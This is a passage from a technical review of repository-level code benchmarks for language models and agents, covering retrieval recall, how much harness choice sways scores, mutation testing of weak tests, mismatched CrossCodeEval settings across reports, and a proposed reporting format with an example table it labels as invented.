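In one comparison, five agents that all used GPT-5 solved between 45.2% and 51.2% of the tasks. The correlation between recall (the share of the needed code an agent found) and tasks solved was about 0.86 when counting files but only 0.34 when counting lines, though neither figure is precise with five agents. More elaborate search software didn't help much. The simplest agent, which used only shell commands, found more of the needed lines than any of the others.

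Finding the code also wasn't enough. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. By the benchmark's measure, GPT-5 dropped about 18% of what it had retrieved and Devstral 2 about 44%. These figures rely on these lists, which may omit code the agents used.

All of these models now have successors, but later studies still find agents that miss files they need. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) collected tasks such as finding the cause of a failed test or the other files that a change affects, and checked the tasks against the repository as it was before the real change. On 287 of the tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent opened none of the needed files in 27–29% of cases, and another agent using an OpenAI model opened none in 35%. Qin and Xie didn't test whether missing these files made the resulting code worse.

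Other recent work gives mixed evidence on that point. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) describes an experiment, Loc2Repair, that separated finding the right files from writing the fix. Several repair models fixed a larger share of bugs when given the search results, which is more direct evidence than a correlation.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two frontier agents on real code changes with and without a guide to the project, such as the AGENTS.md files that many teams now write. The guide did not measurably affect their success. According to the study, the agents failed because they implemented changes poorly, not because they lacked knowledge of the repository. The agents could still search the repository without the guide, so the study did not test them with only the current file.

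*RepoMirage* (2026) found that agents searched more widely when tasks demanded more knowledge of the repository, but had trouble turning what they read into useful edits. *VulContextBench* (2026) found a related problem on security tasks that required agents to find relevant code and label its role. On average, seven models retrieved 24% of the code that the changed code depended on and correctly labelled only about half of that. A test that scores only the search would therefore miss failures to use the code that was found.

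### An agent's score belongs to the whole system

Which model seems best can depend on the coding agent used to run it. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) tested 12 models in three coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks in Claude Code (37.8%) and OpenCode (29.7%), but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in Cline (31.2%). A claim that one model is better than another should therefore specify the agent.

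The software around a model doesn't always affect its score much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult tasks in several versions of Claude Code, including one without the file-editing tools, one without the shell and one that was a year old. The model passed between 34 and 37 tasks with each version, and the old version changed only the cost. However, 45 tasks are too few to detect a small difference, and all the versions came from one company.

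To learn about one part of the system, testers should change only that part. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) keeps the agent fixed and varies the kind of map it receives, such as a map of function calls or of the project's documentation.

### Running the code

Because text comparison is unreliable for longer pieces of code, *ReCUBE* and *CONTEXTBENCH* both run tests. The tests themselves can be wrong, however, and Wu, Peng and colleagues, in *RepoMasterEval* (2024), measured how often. (They are a different team from those behind REPOFORMER and the study of chunking.)

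One benchmark was built from six Python and TypeScript repositories created after March 2023. Code was removed only from lines that each project's tests reach, which gave 288 tasks. A model receives the code before and after the gap and up to five snippets from other files, and its answer passes if all the project's tests succeed.

A test can reach a line without checking what it does. To find such cases, Wu and colleagues used mutation testing, which works as follows:

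1. A program makes small faulty versions of the correct code, for instance by replacing a comparison or deleting a statement.
2. The project's tests run on each faulty version.
3. If the tests still pass, they have missed the fault, and a developer adds a test that catches it.

The extra tests raised the share of faults caught from 73.6% to 84.5% in Python and from 58.0% to 68.2% in TypeScript. The share of code that the tests reached barely changed, so it is a poor guide to their quality. The stricter tests lowered the scores of nearly every model:

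| Model | Python, original tests | Python, more tests | TypeScript, original tests | TypeScript, more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B | 43.5 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 30.6 |
| CodeQwen 7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 20.9 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4 | 25.2 | 22.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

For DeepSeek-Coder in TypeScript, about 12 of the 65 answers that had passed were wrong. The models' ranking stayed the same, but DeepSeek-Coder's lead over CodeQwen in TypeScript fell from 7.5 points to 3.4.

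Running tests doesn't remove the effect of the prompt either. GPT-4 passed 82.3% of HumanEval's problems but only 22.6% of the Python tasks here. Much of that difference seems unrelated to understanding the project. GPT-4 often repeated imports and other code that came before the section it had to fill in, so inserting its answer into the file produced syntax errors.

The strongest evidence for this kind of test comes from a company that used it while developing its own completion model. Wu and colleagues compared three new versions of the model with a baseline, both on the test and by the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. The latest version scored 5.1 points higher than the baseline in Python and 8.1 in TypeScript, and acceptance rose by 1.2 and 3.9 points. Its HumanEval score fell by 14.8 points, so someone who relied on HumanEval would have rejected the version whose suggestions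 programmers accepted more often. The evidence covers one model over one month.

Passing the tests is still a low standard for code that a team has to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and decided what they would accept into their own code.

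In one task, a model had to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line of a long warning with the new function and the other lines directly. The program behaves correctly, but the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its output, so this fails the maintainer's rules. Under such rules, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the whole set, 51.8%, and scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare, which would be too long for testing single lines.

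### Why published scores on one benchmark don't match

Companies that release code models often report CrossCodeEval scores, which look comparable because the benchmark has the same name. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) used prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. OpenAI's ada model did the searching, and up to 12,800 tokens could come from other files. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) allowed 8,192 tokens in total and 2,048 from other files, and used the BM25 results that Ding and colleagues had supplied. It presents the benchmark as a test of fill-in-the-middle completion, so its prompts probably included the code after the cursor. The two reports tested some of the same models and give these edit similarities:

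| Model | Python, 16,000-token setting | Python, 8,192-token setting | TypeScript, 16,000-token setting | TypeScript, 8,192-token setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 74.5 | 63.1 | 43.2 | 76.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 78.7 | 70.5 | 48.6 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 82.4 |

StarCoder2-7B loses 11 points in Python and gains 34 in TypeScript when the setting changes. The ranking of models changes too. StarCoder2-15B is slightly ahead of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in Python in one report and almost nine points behind it in the other. A programming error may have contributed to this reversal. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that the error left StarCoder2-15B with too little training in filling gaps in code, a weakness that a prompt with code on both sides of the cursor would expose.

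The TypeScript column also helps explain the StarCoder models' low edit similarity in that language, noted earlier. Their successors also scored low in the 16,000-token setting but not in the other, so the cause is probably the prompt format or the way the software cuts off the answer, rather than poor knowledge of TypeScript.

Exact match alone can also make one model look far worse than another when their edit similarity is nearly equal. In the Qwen report, StarCoder2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B have edit similarities of 76.8 and 76.4 in TypeScript, but StarCoder2-7B matches only 6.7% of lines exactly, while DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B matches 36.7%. StarCoder2-7B may be repeating a small error in most of its answers, such as an extra bracket at the end.

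A model's score can more than double between two studies that both use BM25 as the retriever. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B completed 14.55% of CrossCodeEval's Python lines exactly in the CARET experiments, where the prompt contained no code after the cursor. The Qwen report, which included that code in the prompt, gives 33.4% for the same model. The two studies also used slightly different sets of items and probably different token limits, so the code after the cursor may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is larger than most of the gains from retrieval that researchers have measured on this benchmark.

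Newer reports have not settled on one method. *Seed-Coder* (2025) uses the same limits as the Qwen report, 8,192 and 2,048 tokens, and states that the model fills a gap with code on both sides, which makes the two reports easier to compare. But *From Completion to Editing* (2026) scores the same models on CrossCodeEval with both the usual fill-in-the-middle prompt and one that asks the model to search for a marked place in the file and replace it. With the second prompt, the software must extract the new code from the answer before scoring it, and this extra step can change the result.

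Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* used version 1.1 of RepoBench, which has repositories from the last three months of 2023 and prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. Scores on that version can't be compared with those Liu and colleagues reported for Codex on the original.

### What a report should contain

A reader could interpret a score much more easily if each report included the following:

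1. Three scores on the same items: with the current file alone, with the context that a real tool would supply, and with reference-aided context. For completion, the last of these is retrieval with reference. For an agent, it could be code that people have verified, as in *CONTEXTBENCH*. The report should call this score an estimate, not a limit.
2. Separate results for items that need no other file, later uses and first uses, as in RepoBench.
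3. The number of items gained and lost when the context changes, along with the number that change when the same test runs twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* uses three control runs for this purpose.
4. The date of each repository snapshot and the date when the model's training data ends.
5. The exact conditions. For a prompt, these are whether it includes the code after the cursor, the total token limit, the limit for other files, the retriever and its query, and the rule for cutting off the answer. For an agent, they are the software and its version, the tools, and the limits on time and cost.

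Here is an example of such a report. **All the numbers and settings are invented.** A model completes 1,000 gaps in repositories restored to the day before each change, and all the changes are later than its training data. The prompt holds up to 8,192 tokens and includes the code on both sides of the gap. BM25 retrieves up to 2,048 tokens from other files for the prompt. An answer counts as correct if the project's tests pass.

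| Type of item | Items | Current file only | With BM25 | With the answer in the search query | Gained with BM25 | Lost with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no other file | 600 | 420 (70%) | 408 (68%) | 417 (69.5%) | 12 | 24 |
| Needs another file, use already shown | 200 | 90 (45%) | 104 (52%) | 116 (58%) | 26 | 12 |
| Needs another file, first use | 200 | 20 (10%) | 76 (38%) | 120 (60%) | 60 | 4 |
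| All | 1,000 | 530 (53%) | 588 (58.8%) | 653 (65.3%) | 98 | 40 |

The in-file score seems to understate this model, but mostly on first uses, where the score rises from 10% to 38%. A better search would probably help further, because the model completes 44 more of these items when the query includes the answer. It still fails on the remaining 80 first uses, and the table can't show whether the model is too weak or the search still missed the definitions.

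The added code seems to do some harm where the model doesn't need it, since 24 items became wrong and only 12 became right. But the evidence is weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time by chance. A second run with the same prompt would show how many items change even without added code.

The overall gain of 5.8 points depends on the mix of items. If 80% of a programmer's gaps need no other file and the rest are split equally between the other two types, the same results give 61.5% with the current file alone and 63.4% with BM25, a gain of 1.9 points.

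If another company reported 62% for its own model on these 1,000 items but used 16,000-token prompts and a different retriever, the reader could not conclude that its model was better. Someone would have to run both models under the same conditions.
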